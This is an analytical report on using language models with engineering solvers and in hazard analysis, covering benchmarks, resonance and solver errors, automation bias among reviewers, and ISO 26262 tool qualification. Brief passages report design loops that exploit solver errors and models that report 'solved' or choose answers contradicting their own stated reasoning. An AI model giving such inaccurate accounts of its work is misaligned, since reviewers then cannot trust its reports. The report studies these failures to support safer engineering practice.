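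Because o3 is well out of date, the types of error are more informative than the scores. Calculation slips made up less than 10% of the errors from three language models, while missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints made up 55% to 67%. A solver will detect a broken constraint if someone has written that constraint down, but it cannot show that a constraint is missing.

*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could build bridges, vehicles and rockets in Besiege, a construction game with realistic physics. GPT-5's bridges held the required load in 86% of attempts across the shortest gap, 59% across a longer one and 11% across the longest. No other language model exceeded about 3% on the longest gap. Software checked each part as the model added it and rejected any that collided with another part. But the load test came only after the model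 finished the bridge, so a design could pass every earlier check and still collapse.

A language model can also write the solver's input. *Rethinking Scientific Modeling* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could turn descriptions of 128 buildings into programs that model each structure in OpenSees. The tests checked whether the program ran, whether the building's natural period (the time it takes to sway back and forth once) matched a reference value, and whether the structure complied with engineering rules for earthquakes. The table below shows the share of buildings for which at least one of five attempts succeeded.

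| Language model | Program ran | Period matched | Complied with rules | Period and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 21% | 49% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 7% | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 59% | 23% | 32% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 32% | 35% | 17% |

A program can run to the end and print a vibration period and a set of forces even if the structure it models doesn't resemble the building, so a successful run is weak evidence that the results are right. In 640 programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main rule violation was excessive drift, meaning that the building moved too far sideways.

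The period check is less reliable than it looks because its reference values came from empirical formulas, which give only a rough estimate for a particular building. Some mismatches may therefore not be errors by the language model. But the compliance check is separate, and even the best language model passed it for fewer than half the buildings.

Jiang and colleagues also trained small open models on this task, using OpenSees to score their programs. One with 8 billion parameters improved from under 1% to 75% on the combined check, far higher than the score of any commercial language model in the table. This shows that solver feedback can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. But the training rewarded programs for matching a reference period, which is also part of the test, and it covered only simplified two-dimensional concrete frames that behave elastically.

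### When the language model writes the equations

*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.5 to choose parts for a small quadcopter and a line-following robot. In the first, GPT-5.5 picked the parts from catalogues itself. In the second, it drafted an engineering model, the equations and limits that any set of parts would have to satisfy. A designer corrected the draft, and an optimiser then searched the catalogues for the best trade-offs between cost, speed and payload. The catalogues allowed about 77 billion combinations for the quadcopter and 22 trillion for the line follower.

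Wilhelm and colleagues checked 30 of the direct designs against the finished engineering models and could not confirm that any was feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint. The other seven used parts whose catalogue entries lacked the data for a full check. For example, many of the quadcopter motors had no figure for continuous power, the power a motor can sustain without a break.

This result looks worse for GPT-5.5 than it is. The direct designs had to meet constraints that GPT-5.5 had never seen, and a human expert's designs often failed to meet them too. The expert had written a separate engineering model of the line follower, which produced 69 optimal designs. Of these, 34 broke a constraint in the engineering model that GPT-5.5 had helped to write. That model produced 34 designs of its own, and only 7 of them met the expert's constraints.

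The largest disagreement was about batteries. The expert counted all of a battery's listed energy, while the other engineering model allowed for losses and assumed that only part of the energy was usable. The quadcopter's engineering model shows how much such an assumption can matter. It treats 80% of the battery's energy as usable and requires ten minutes of flight. Take a battery of 20 watt-hours and a quadcopter that draws 100 watts:

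all of the energy: 20 × 60 / 100 = 12 minutes, which passes

80% of the energy: 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 minutes, which fails

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a design or calculation meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the engineering model fit the real world. The optimiser can guarantee that a design satisfies the equations, but it cannot establish whether 80% is the right figure for this battery. Wilhelm and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the engineering model and the catalogue.

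They also compared early drafts with the finished version. The first draft to include all three goals produced 43 optimal designs for the line follower, but 19 of them broke a constraint in the finished version. If the designer had stopped at that draft, the optimiser would have returned all 43 with the same guarantee. The later revisions added drag at the robot's rear contact point, used more cautious constants, and included corrections based on earlier observations of physical systems.

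The main benefit of this method is that engineers can see the assumptions. When GPT-5.5 picks a battery directly, any assumption about usable energy may stay hidden. In an engineering model, that assumption is a number on its own line, which engineers can question, measure and change.

### A full table can still be incomplete

Software can also prevent some omissions in a hazard analysis. In the STPA tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, the language model first lists the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The software then takes every command in the control structure and creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action:

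number of slots = 4 × number of commands

A brake controller with the commands "apply" and "release" gets eight slots. The language model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why that type does not apply. One slot covers releasing the brake too late, so the model cannot skip that case.

But the software creates slots only for the commands the language model has listed. Tetteh and colleagues gave the same system description to several language models and counted the slots in each analysis. GPT-4o's analysis had 48, Gemini 2.5 Flash's had 128 and Claude Sonnet 4's had 248. At four slots per command, these analyses covered 12, 32 and 62 commands. The software had created every slot for the listed commands in all three, but Claude Sonnet 4 had listed about five times as many commands as GPT-4o.

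The longest analysis is not necessarily the best, because it may split one command into several or include trivial ones. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineers had scored the results, so nobody knows how many important commands each language model missed.

The Shell accident at Moerdijk shows both ways such a table could fail. If the language model had left the automatic closing of the flare route out of the control structure, the table would have had no slot for it. If it had included the command, the software would have created a slot for when closing the route is dangerous and required the language model to fill it. To do so correctly, the language model would have had to identify the risk of gas building up behind the closed valve during a start-up.

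How the tool handles its own failures also matters. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 returned incomplete text for eight slots, and the software marked them "not applicable". The log recorded the failures, but an engineer who read only the table might think someone had considered those cases and found no hazard. A separate label for unanswered slots would avoid this.

The tool then checks the finished analysis for vague words such as "adequate", citations of standards that are not on its list, and missing links between hazards and constraints. If it finds errors, it will not produce a PDF for distribution unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the block. These checks on form are useful, but a rule that a car must brake within 200 milliseconds would pass the vagueness check even if the car needed to brake within 100.

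### A bracket that passes the wrong check

The motor bracket can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it is a flat plate 7.5 mm thick, and the motor's weight stresses it to 30% of yield. The limit is 50%, so the language model thins the plate to 6.5 mm to save weight. The stress rises to 40% of yield, and the bracket passes.

The motor turns 50 times a second, and any slight imbalance shakes the bracket at that frequency, 50 Hz. The bracket also has a natural frequency, at which it vibrates if somebody strikes it:

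f = (1 / 2π) × √(k / m)

Here k is the bracket's stiffness and m is the mass of the motor, which is much heavier than the plate. When the shaking frequency is close to f, each push arrives in time with the bracket's own movement and the vibration builds up. This is resonance. The vibration is larger than the deflection under a steady force of the same size by the factor

A = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

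where r = 50 / f, and ζ measures how quickly vibration dies away. The table assumes ζ = 0.02. It also uses the fact that the stiffness of a plate in bending varies with the cube of its thickness, while the stress varies with the inverse square.

| Thickness | Static stress, share of yield | Natural frequency | Amplification A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 mm | 30% | 60 Hz | 3.3 |
| 7.0 mm | 34% | 54 Hz | 6.8 |
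| 6.5 mm | 40% | 48 Hz | 10.6 |
| 6.0 mm | 47% | 43 Hz | 2.8 |

Every row passes the static check. The thinnest plate has the highest static stress but the lowest amplification once the motor is at full speed, although the motor has to pass through 43 Hz each time it starts. Neither an engineer nor a language model could tell from the static results that 6.5 mm is a particularly bad choice.

Suppose the imbalance, applied as a steady force, would add only 5% of yield to the stress in the 6.5 mm plate. With resonance, it alternately adds and subtracts 53%, so the stress swings between −13% and 93% of yield 50 times a second. The plate does not bend permanently, but it can crack from fatigue. Under the power law for fatigue, with a material exponent of m = 3, stress swings 10.6 times larger shorten the plate's life by a factor of nearly 1,200. The motor completes a million cycles in less than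 six hours.

The solver made no error. It could have calculated the plate's natural frequency in seconds, but neither the engineer nor the language model set up a vibration run. The feedback made things worse because the language model thinned the plate a little more after each passing result, which brought its natural frequency closer to the motor's frequency.

Resonance is a textbook topic, so a language model may well suggest a vibration simulation if an engineer asks what else to check. A company could also require one for every part that carries a rotating machine, but that rule would miss a bracket that holds only a sensor and shares a frame with a motor. To catch that case, somebody has to trace the vibration through the frame, which requires causal understanding of the layout.

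To test whether a language model requests vibration runs when a design needs them, a company could write pairs of otherwise identical design briefs, one with a motor on the frame and one with a cabinet of the same weight, and count how often the model requests a run for each. A model that always requests one is wasteful but safe. A model that requests one only when the motor sits directly on the bracket is relying on a familiar pattern.

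### Wrong supports and missing physics

A vibration run can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the bracket is a beam held at both ends, with the motor in the middle. A solver needs boundary conditions, which specify how the supports hold the beam. Clamping the ends so they cannot rotate makes the beam four times as stiff as it would be on hinges and halves the greatest stress. It also doubles the natural frequency, which varies with the square root of the stiffness.

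| Ends of the beam | Static stress, share of yield | Natural frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped | 20% | 96 Hz |
| Hinged | 40% | 48 Hz |

If the language model specifies clamped ends but the bolts let the ends turn almost freely, the solver will put the natural frequency well above 50 Hz when it is actually close to 50 Hz. Using smaller finite elements won't correct this, because the results will converge on the answer for a clamped beam. Real bolted joints usually fall between these two cases. The loop could run both cases automatically and alert an engineer if only one passes, but somebody first has to recognise that the supports are in doubt.

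A simulation also omits any physics that its engineering model does not include. An elastic engineering model, such as those in Jiang and colleagues' study, assumes that a building springs back from any load, so it cannot show how concrete cracks or steel yields in a severe earthquake. A simulation of the Moerdijk start-up that repeated the false assumption that the catalyst was nonreactive would have included no reaction to produce gas, and so would have shown no explosion.

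### Designs that exploit the solver

Repeated revision creates a further risk, because it favours designs for which the solver is wrong in the right direction. Suppose the limit is 50% of yield and a design's true stress is 55%. The solver's errors vary from one version of the design to the next, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The solver will then put the stress below the limit for about 16% of versions. If the language model makes ten revisions that leave the true stress unchanged, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

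1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%

So a loop that stops as soon as a design passes can turn a check that is right 84% of the time into one that usually accepts a bad design. Real solver errors are less random than this, which can make matters worse. In elastic theory, for example, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner is infinite, and the figure the solver gives depends on how finely it divides the metal there. With coarse divisions, a language model could remove the rounding from a corner with little change in the reported stress, even though the real part would be much more likely to crack.

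Badly chosen scores cause similar problems in training. Jiang and colleagues gave a program at least 70% of the marks for physical correctness if it ran and produced a period, even if the period was off by more than 40%. This encourages programs that run, which a small model has to learn first, but adds only a modest reward for getting the physics right.

A game engine allows more obvious exploits. The rockets in Xia and colleagues' tests fly by firing water cannons, a sensible design in the game Besiege that would be useless for launching a real rocket.

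As a precaution, an engineer can check the final design with a different solver or a finer mesh, using results the language model never saw during the design loop. If this second check rejects many designs that passed the first, the company has learned that the loop is producing designs that pass because of errors in the first check. If someone then gives those rejections to the language model for another round of revision, the second check becomes part of the loop and loses most of its value.

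### What physical testing adds

The solver's results depend on the load cases, supports, physics and limits, which someone has to choose for it. Someone also has to notice when a change to one part requires a new calculation on another, which nobody did at the Hyatt Regency. A language model can suggest these choices and recalculations, and an engineer can accept or reject them, but a pass from the solver is no evidence that the suggestions were right.

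A physical test is different because a prototype obeys all the physics, including any that nobody thought to model. An engineer who bolts the motor to the bracket and switches it on will probably feel or hear the vibration, even if the test was meant to check something else. The engineer can also test for vibration deliberately by tapping the bracket with a hammer and recording the response with a sensor, which gives the natural frequency in a few minutes. The tap test includes the real bolts, so it also reveals wrong boundary conditions in the simulation.

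Tests can mislead too, as de Havilland's fatigue test did when it used a section of the Comet's cabin that had already been overloaded. Choosing a specimen that matches the product in the ways that matter is another causal judgement. A company also can't learn much about twenty years of corrosion from a test of a few hours, and it can't stage every crash or fire.

Tests are therefore most useful when engineers also use them to correct the solver. If the solver gives 96 Hz and the tap test gives 48 Hz, the beam must be only a quarter as stiff as the engineering model assumes, which suggests that the supports are modelled incorrectly. After correcting the supports in the model, the engineer can run the solver on load cases that are too slow, costly or dangerous to test.

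## Whether human reviewers catch what the model misses

Most proposals for using language models in hazard analysis leave the final decision to an engineer. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), for example, presents a framework that automates as much of a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) as possible but depends on an expert to check and correct the results. The expert has to remove incorrect rows and notice any that are missing.

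Reviewers usually find it easier to strike out a wrong entry than to notice a missing one, because the wrong entry is on the page. To notice that a HAZOP worksheet has no row for reverse flow in a cooling pipe, the engineer has to go through the guide words for that pipe again, which is the work the model should have saved.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, can affect both tasks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Errors of commission are easier to study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an aeroplane-identification task, but it could measure only errors of commission because participants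 never had to find anything without first seeing a suggestion.

### Studies of analysts working with a model

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, introduced the term co-hazard analysis, in which an analyst questions a language model about a design and uses its answers as a second source of ideas. They tried it on three increasingly complex water heater designs, asking the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 questions, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could heat the outgoing water above 90°C. The two of them then reviewed every answer and marked each word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

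Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. One error was the claim that the inflow valve does not affect the water temperature, although cold water flowing in cools the tank. Experienced analysts can easily catch a mistake like this.

But the experiment did not test whether they would notice a missing hazard. Diemert and Weber wrote the list of dangerous events themselves and built each question from STPA's guide phrases. They also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events, because in earlier trials it had added others, such as the water freezing. This made the answers easier to score, but it ruled out the unprompted suggestions that an analyst might want most. Diemert and Weber did not compare the results with those of analysts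 working alone.

In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) reports better results for a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. A panel of functional safety professionals compared ChatGPT's output with the required performance levels in a published reference report, then prompted it again with feedback on any discrepancies. Within two rounds, the output fully matched the reference for all four machines. On average, the panel rated the method 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.95 for saving time.

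The complete agreement is weak evidence, because the procedure continued until the output matched the reference. The scale runs from a to e, but every reference level in these cases was c or d. A program that always answered c, and moved up one level if the experts objected, would also have reached complete agreement within two rounds. ChatGPT got cues from people who had the answers, but reviewers of a new machine have no such reference. Iyenghar adds that ChatGPT identified scenarios that were not in the reference. This is a more promising result for hazard analysis, but agreement with the reference does not measure it.

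In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) of the University of York had a customised GPT-4 draft fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures. They analysed four systems 15 to 20 times each and compared the drafts with human-drawn trees. They reported their own experience of correcting the model and had no separate panel of reviewers. A draft typically needed 5 to 10 attempts at correction and could still contain errors afterwards.

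One system supplied air to an aircraft cabin through two air-conditioning packs, both of which had to work. The failure of either pack was therefore enough to cause trouble, so the tree needed an OR gate. GPT-4 repeatedly chose an AND gate, which means that both packs have to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each pack has an independent 1% chance of failing:

OR gate: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

AND gate: 0.01² = 0.01%

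The wrong gate makes the failure look about 200 times rarer than it is. Clegg and colleagues could correct the gate because they knew the system. They warn that a user who didn't already know the design would find it hard to trust the analysis.

There is still a case for using such drafts. Clegg (2024), in *Why was FLAGPT making errors and should we blame the underlying mode?*, estimates that a person would do the job better but take three to seven times as long. Most users in the York group preferred correcting a flawed draft to starting from nothing. But Clegg's estimate compares the time taken to produce a tree, and a fair estimate of the time saved would also account for the time spent searching for failures that the draft left out.

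*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) measures how many of a model's unsafe control actions and loss scenarios an engineer accepts as valid. This also covers only the first task, so a model that listed 3 valid hazards and missed 97 would get a perfect score. None of these studies measured how many missing hazards a reviewer would notice without an answer key.

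### Automation bias among professionals

Better-controlled experiments come from medicine and software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

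These falls overstate the harm somewhat, because some of the gap probably comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. The error rate was also high, and the researchers had simulated the AI. Still, experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, so a company cannot assume that its senior engineers are unaffected.

Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who were free to ignore the model's advice. The registry entry, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, lists an enrolment of 44. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, doctors who received deliberate errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, while those who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%. The difference is 11.6 points, though the newsletter gives it as 14. If the errors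 did not affect the other three cases, accuracy in the cases with errors fell by about 23 points.

Other experts have been much better at resisting bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it worsened the experts' performance when reversals occurred.

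*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence was much weaker for experts doing tasks from their own jobs than for online workers judging matters they had no stake in. An engineer reviewing the worksheet for a familiar plant may therefore reject more bad rows than the mammogram results suggest.

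*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) comes closer to testing whether reviewers catch omissions. In its experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed programs by hand, with a ChatGPT review, or with a review that the researchers had written to cover all the major issues and presented as ChatGPT's. The developers adopted 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They concentrated on the places the automated review highlighted, which could lead them to overlook problems elsewhere. They saved no time overall because they had to verify the comments.

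The effort a correction takes also affects whether reviewers make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. In an FMEA, deleting a bad row takes one keystroke, while adding a missing one means working out its causes, effects, ratings and controls. That extra work gives reviewers a reason not to look too hard for missing rows, especially near the end of a long table.

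### How much the order of work matters

Suppose, for illustration, that a design has 1,000 hazards, of which a model misses 10% and an unaided reviewer misses 20%. If the two work separately and their misses are independent, the reviewer finds 80 of the 100 hazards the model missed, leaving 20, or 2% of the total. If the reviewer reads the model's list first and then finds only half of the 100 hazards the model missed, 50 remain, or 5%.

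In general, if m is the share of hazards the model misses and f is the share of those that the reviewer finds, the share that remains is

m × (1 − f)

The effect of a reviewer's lost attention depends heavily on how good the model is:

| Share of the model's misses that the reviewer finds | Hazards remaining if the model misses 10% | Hazards remaining if the model misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent work) | 2% | 8% |
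| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% | 36% |

A reviewer working alone would miss 20% of the harms. With the better model, even a reviewer who adds almost nothing ends up with a more complete list than that. With the weaker model, a reviewer who finds half of the harms it missed does no better than one working alone, and a reviewer who finds a tenth of them does much worse.

The reviewer can also remove correct rows. If the reviewer wrongly deletes 2% of the better model's 900 correct rows, the number of hazards missed would rise by 18, from 50 to 68, or 6.8% of the total. A company that rewards reviewers for shortening a worksheet should expect to lose some hazards this way.

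The most important number is f, and nobody seems to have measured it for hazard analysts. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a theory of why it might be low. The model's list suggests which kinds of hazard are relevant, checking its rows uses up the time for exploring, and reviewers doubt findings of their own that the model did not make. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the first draft took minutes. Siddique multiplies an assumed value for each effect:

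0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

On these assumptions, a reviewer who reads the model's list first finds missing hazards at only a tenth of the usual rate. An analyst who would find 85% of hazards alone, reviewing the list of a model that finds 65%, would end up with a list covering 68%. Siddique says the values are not measurements and calls for controlled studies to measure them.

The formula also implies that the model must find about 84% of hazards before an analyst who reads its list first does as well as one working alone. Siddique puts this threshold at 74%, but at 74% the formula gives a combined list covering only 76% of hazards. The correction strengthens Siddique's case, but all of these figures rest on the same guesses. If reviewers kept half their ability instead of a tenth, the combined list would cover about 80%, and reading the model's list first would lower coverage by 5 percentage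 points instead of 17.

### Whether the model's reasons help a reviewer

Language models usually explain their answers, and a reviewer might hope to judge a row by the explanation. Diemert and Weber found ChatGPT's explanations more useful than a bare yes or no, even when they were wrong. Reading them prompted the two analysts to think critically and sometimes led to insights that were not in the answer. This benefit depends on a reader who knows enough to challenge the explanations.

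The medical evidence is less encouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer and then its chain of reasoning, but seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers. However, the study's estimates of the size of the effect are very imprecise, with confidence intervals running from about 6 to several thousand.

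*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which may explain the mixed results. For example, if a model rates a hazard C1 because "the driver has enough time to react", an engineer can't check this without working out the case. If the model instead writes that a car at 40 km/h stops in 25.5 metres and the pedestrian is 33 metres away, the engineer can check the calculation in a minute, and may notice that it ignores the acceleration from the fault.

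A model's answer may also not follow from its stated reasoning. In the York trial, GPT-4 correctly explained that the cabin needed both air-conditioning packs, then chose the gate that contradicted its explanation. Some of the models in Yang and Wang's mechanics tests likewise described a flaw but still reported "solved". A reviewer who read only the reasoning in these cases would have misjudged the answer. These examples don't show how often such mismatches occur in hazard worksheets.

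An engineer can test a stated reason by changing only the fact it relies on and asking again in a new session. For example, the engineer could shorten the 33-metre gap to 15 metres, which is too short to stop in. If the rating stays at C1, the gap did not determine it, even if the model's explanation cites it. If the rating rises, the model responds to the gap, though other details may have influenced the rating too. Repeating the question a few times would help separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation between runs.

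Such a test takes a few minutes per row, so a team could reserve it for ratings that determine how much safety work follows. It doesn't help reviewers find missing hazards, because a model normally gives reasons only for the rows it writes. Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool is a partial exception, since it requires the model to give a reason for each type of unsafe action it leaves out.

### Five ways to arrange the review

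Companies can change the order of work, the information in each row, or how they check the reviewers. No one has fully tested any of these options in hazard analysis.

| Arrangement | Evidence so far | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads the model's list first | Small hazard-analysis studies, none of which measured missed hazards | Least, if reviewers do not search for gaps |
| Reviewer makes a list first, then merges it with the model's | Deciding first reduces over-reliance in other tasks | A full analysis, plus merging |
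| Model challenges a finished human analysis | A trial version for fault trees, and theory | A full analysis, plus checking the additions |
| Every row needs a source or calculation | A proposal with an evaluation plan | Checking each source |
| Company plants known errors | Used in code-review experiments | Preparing, scoring and removing the errors |

Reviewers are probably most tempted to read the model's list first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two versions of a tool at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that gave developers a model's review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the first, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study reports their preferences, so it doesn't show which version led them to find more faults.

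Analysing a design before seeing the model's list of hazards protects the reviewer's independence. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that making people decide first reduces over-reliance on AI advice. Analysing first also preserves the insight engineers gain from doing the work, which a count of hazards doesn't measure. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, argues that this insight is the main value of hazard analysis, and that nobody can judge from the finished document how much engineers gained. An engineer who has worked out why a valve is dangerous may recognise the same danger when a colleague moves the valve a year later.

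The drawback is that the company saves almost no expert time. An analysis that takes 40 hours by hand still takes 40 hours, plus perhaps several more to merge the lists. The analysis improves, and whether that is worth the extra hours depends on how much harm a missed hazard could do.

In the third arrangement, the model sees the finished human list and looks for gaps. Siddique cites work by Shentu and Trapp in which a model suggests further causes for fault trees drawn by people. The analyst only has to check the suggestions, which takes less time than reconciling two complete lists. But seeing the human list may narrow the model's search, just as seeing the model's list can narrow a person's. A company could reduce this risk by having the model make its own list in a separate session first.

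Siddique's formulas put the challenger arrangement slightly ahead, with 90% of hazards found compared with 88% for independent work, but this ranking is unreliable. The 88% figure is for three analysts. With one analyst, the formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% the analyst would find alone. Merging a second list can't remove hazards from the first, so the formula must be wrong for that case. For the same analyst and model, merging independent lists should find at least as many hazards as a challenge, provided nobody discards good entries.

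Requiring evidence for each row mainly helps reviewers strike out unsupported rows. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the entry for every hazard, cause or safeguard of a medical device should list its assumptions and review status, with links to its sources. Experts would inspect the evidence before accepting an entry and record their reasons. The paper includes a plan to measure coverage, unsupported claims and review effort, but no results. Checking a citation may take longer than reading the row, especially if the source is a long design document.

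Links can expose some gaps if they also run from each function of the design to its hazards. An engineer could then see that nobody had listed a hazard for the cooling valve. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself, it listed the loss of such links as a hazard, because reviewers could not detect gaps in coverage without them. But a function linked to only one trivial hazard looks as complete as one that a team has studied for a week.

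Planting errors in a document measures how well reviewers catch them. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, injected faults into code that developers had to review and labelled some of the code as AI-generated. A company could do the same with hazard worksheets, but it would have to delete correct rows to test whether reviewers notice gaps, because adding false rows would test only whether they strike out errors.

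Suppose a company tests a reviewer by removing 20 known hazards from a model's list, and the reviewer restores 9. The estimate of f, the share of missing hazards the reviewer catches, is then 45%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The removed hazards were also already known, so they may be easier to find than hazards everyone has missed. Someone has to record every change and restore the worksheet afterwards, or the removed hazards could be left out of the finished analysis.

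A faster compromise is to analyse only part of the design independently. For example, a team could choose a fifth of the functions at random and work through them before opening the model's list, which would take about 8 of the original 40 hours. If the team found 40 hazards and the model had listed 34 of them, the model missed about 15% of the hazards the engineers found. The team could then decide whether the other functions also need a full analysis. The sample has to be random because engineers who choose the functions themselves may pick the ones they already understand.

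## Who answers for the analysis

A company has to defend the finished analysis to assessors, regulators and sometimes a court, however it arranges its reviews. The main safety standards and product laws don't forbid using a language model, but they hold the company and its engineers responsible for the result. Some also require evidence that the software was fit for the job.

### Tool qualification in ISO 26262

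ISO 26262, the car safety standard that sets out hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), has a clause on confidence in software tools. According to *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, a guide from the software company itemis, the clause applies to analysis tools as well as compilers. The current edition dates from 2018, when no language model could draft a HARA, but the clause's procedure is general enough to cover language models.

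The company first plans how it will use the tool. According to Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools*, the plan must include, among other things, the tool's identity and configuration, the task, and the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) at stake. The evaluation then has four steps.

1. Tool impact (TI): could a malfunction introduce an error into the product, or let an existing one through? The answer is TI1 if the company can argue that it could not, and TI2 otherwise.
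2. Tool error detection (TD): how confident is the company that it would prevent or catch such an error? High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3.
3. Tool confidence level (TCL): the company reads this from the table below.
4. Evidence: TCL1 requires no qualification. TCL2 and TCL3 do, and TCL3 is the more demanding.

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
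| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The chip designer Arm gives a text editor as a typical TCL1 tool and a compiler as a typical TCL3 tool. A language model that fills in a HARA produces text, but it also determines the content, so it is closer to the compiler.

A tool's confidence level depends on how the company uses it, so a vendor can't sell a language model that is TCL1 for every purpose. Siemens warns that claims that a tool has "achieved" a confidence level are often misleading for this reason.

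### Applying the procedure to a drafted HARA

If a model drafts the HARA for a car's drive system, it might rate unrequested acceleration as QM when it should be ASIL B, or leave out a hazard. Either error could reach the product, so the tool impact is TI2.

In one version of the process, a team carries out the whole HARA without seeing the model's draft, then compares the two. The comparison will show any disagreement about a rating. If the model omits a hazard, the team's list will still contain it unless the team omitted it too, in which case the company is no worse off than without the model. The company can reasonably claim TD1, which gives TCL1. The claim fails if the team deletes its own rows or lowers its own ratings merely because the model disagreed.

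In the other version, an engineer reads the model's table, corrects it and signs it. Later stages of development are unlikely to expose a missing hazard, because a hazard left out of the HARA gets no safety goal, requirements or tests. ISO 26262 also calls for an independent reviewer to confirm the HARA, but that person usually starts from the finished document too. Since nobody has measured how many missing hazards such reviewers find, it would be hard to justify a better rating than TD3, which gives TCL3. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) similarly predicts that several of the tools used to train and test machine-learning systems will need TCL2 or TCL3, because their errors are hard to detect by other means.

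| | Independent re-analysis | Review of the draft only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool impact | TI2 | TI2 |
| Error detection | TD1 | TD3, or TD2 with good data on reviewers |
| Confidence level | TCL1 | TCL3, or TCL2 |
| Evidence needed | Record of the re-analysis | Qualification of the model |

A HARA also creates a circular problem, because the plan has to state the highest ASIL at stake but the HARA determines the ASILs. If the model wrongly rated every hazard QM and the company used those ratings in its plan, the error would also reduce the evidence required for the model. The company can avoid this by assuming ASIL D until engineers have settled the ratings.

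At TCL3, the standard offers four methods of qualification and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the ASIL.

| Method | Highly recommended for | Difficulty with a general-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from earlier use | ASIL A and B | Few companies have a long record with one version |
| Evaluation of how the developer built the tool | ASIL A and B | The developer has to disclose its process |
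| Validation by testing | ASIL C and D | Someone has to know the right answers |
| Development under a safety standard | ASIL C and D | Developers do not normally build these models that way |

According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a company that relies on past use to qualify a tool must show that it used the tool for the same purpose in comparable cases. Two years of using a model to write emails or software would not qualify it to rate hazards.

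Validation is the most realistic method for a company that can't see inside the model. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) used it for a program that detects violations of a specification, and considered a subset of the possible test cases sufficient. Testing only a subset is easier to accept for a program that applies fixed rules than for a language model. By the rule of three, even hundreds of correct answers from a language model support only a modest claim about its reliability. The existing results are also poor, and a company could not use SAFARI's ASIL scores to justify unsupervised ratings.

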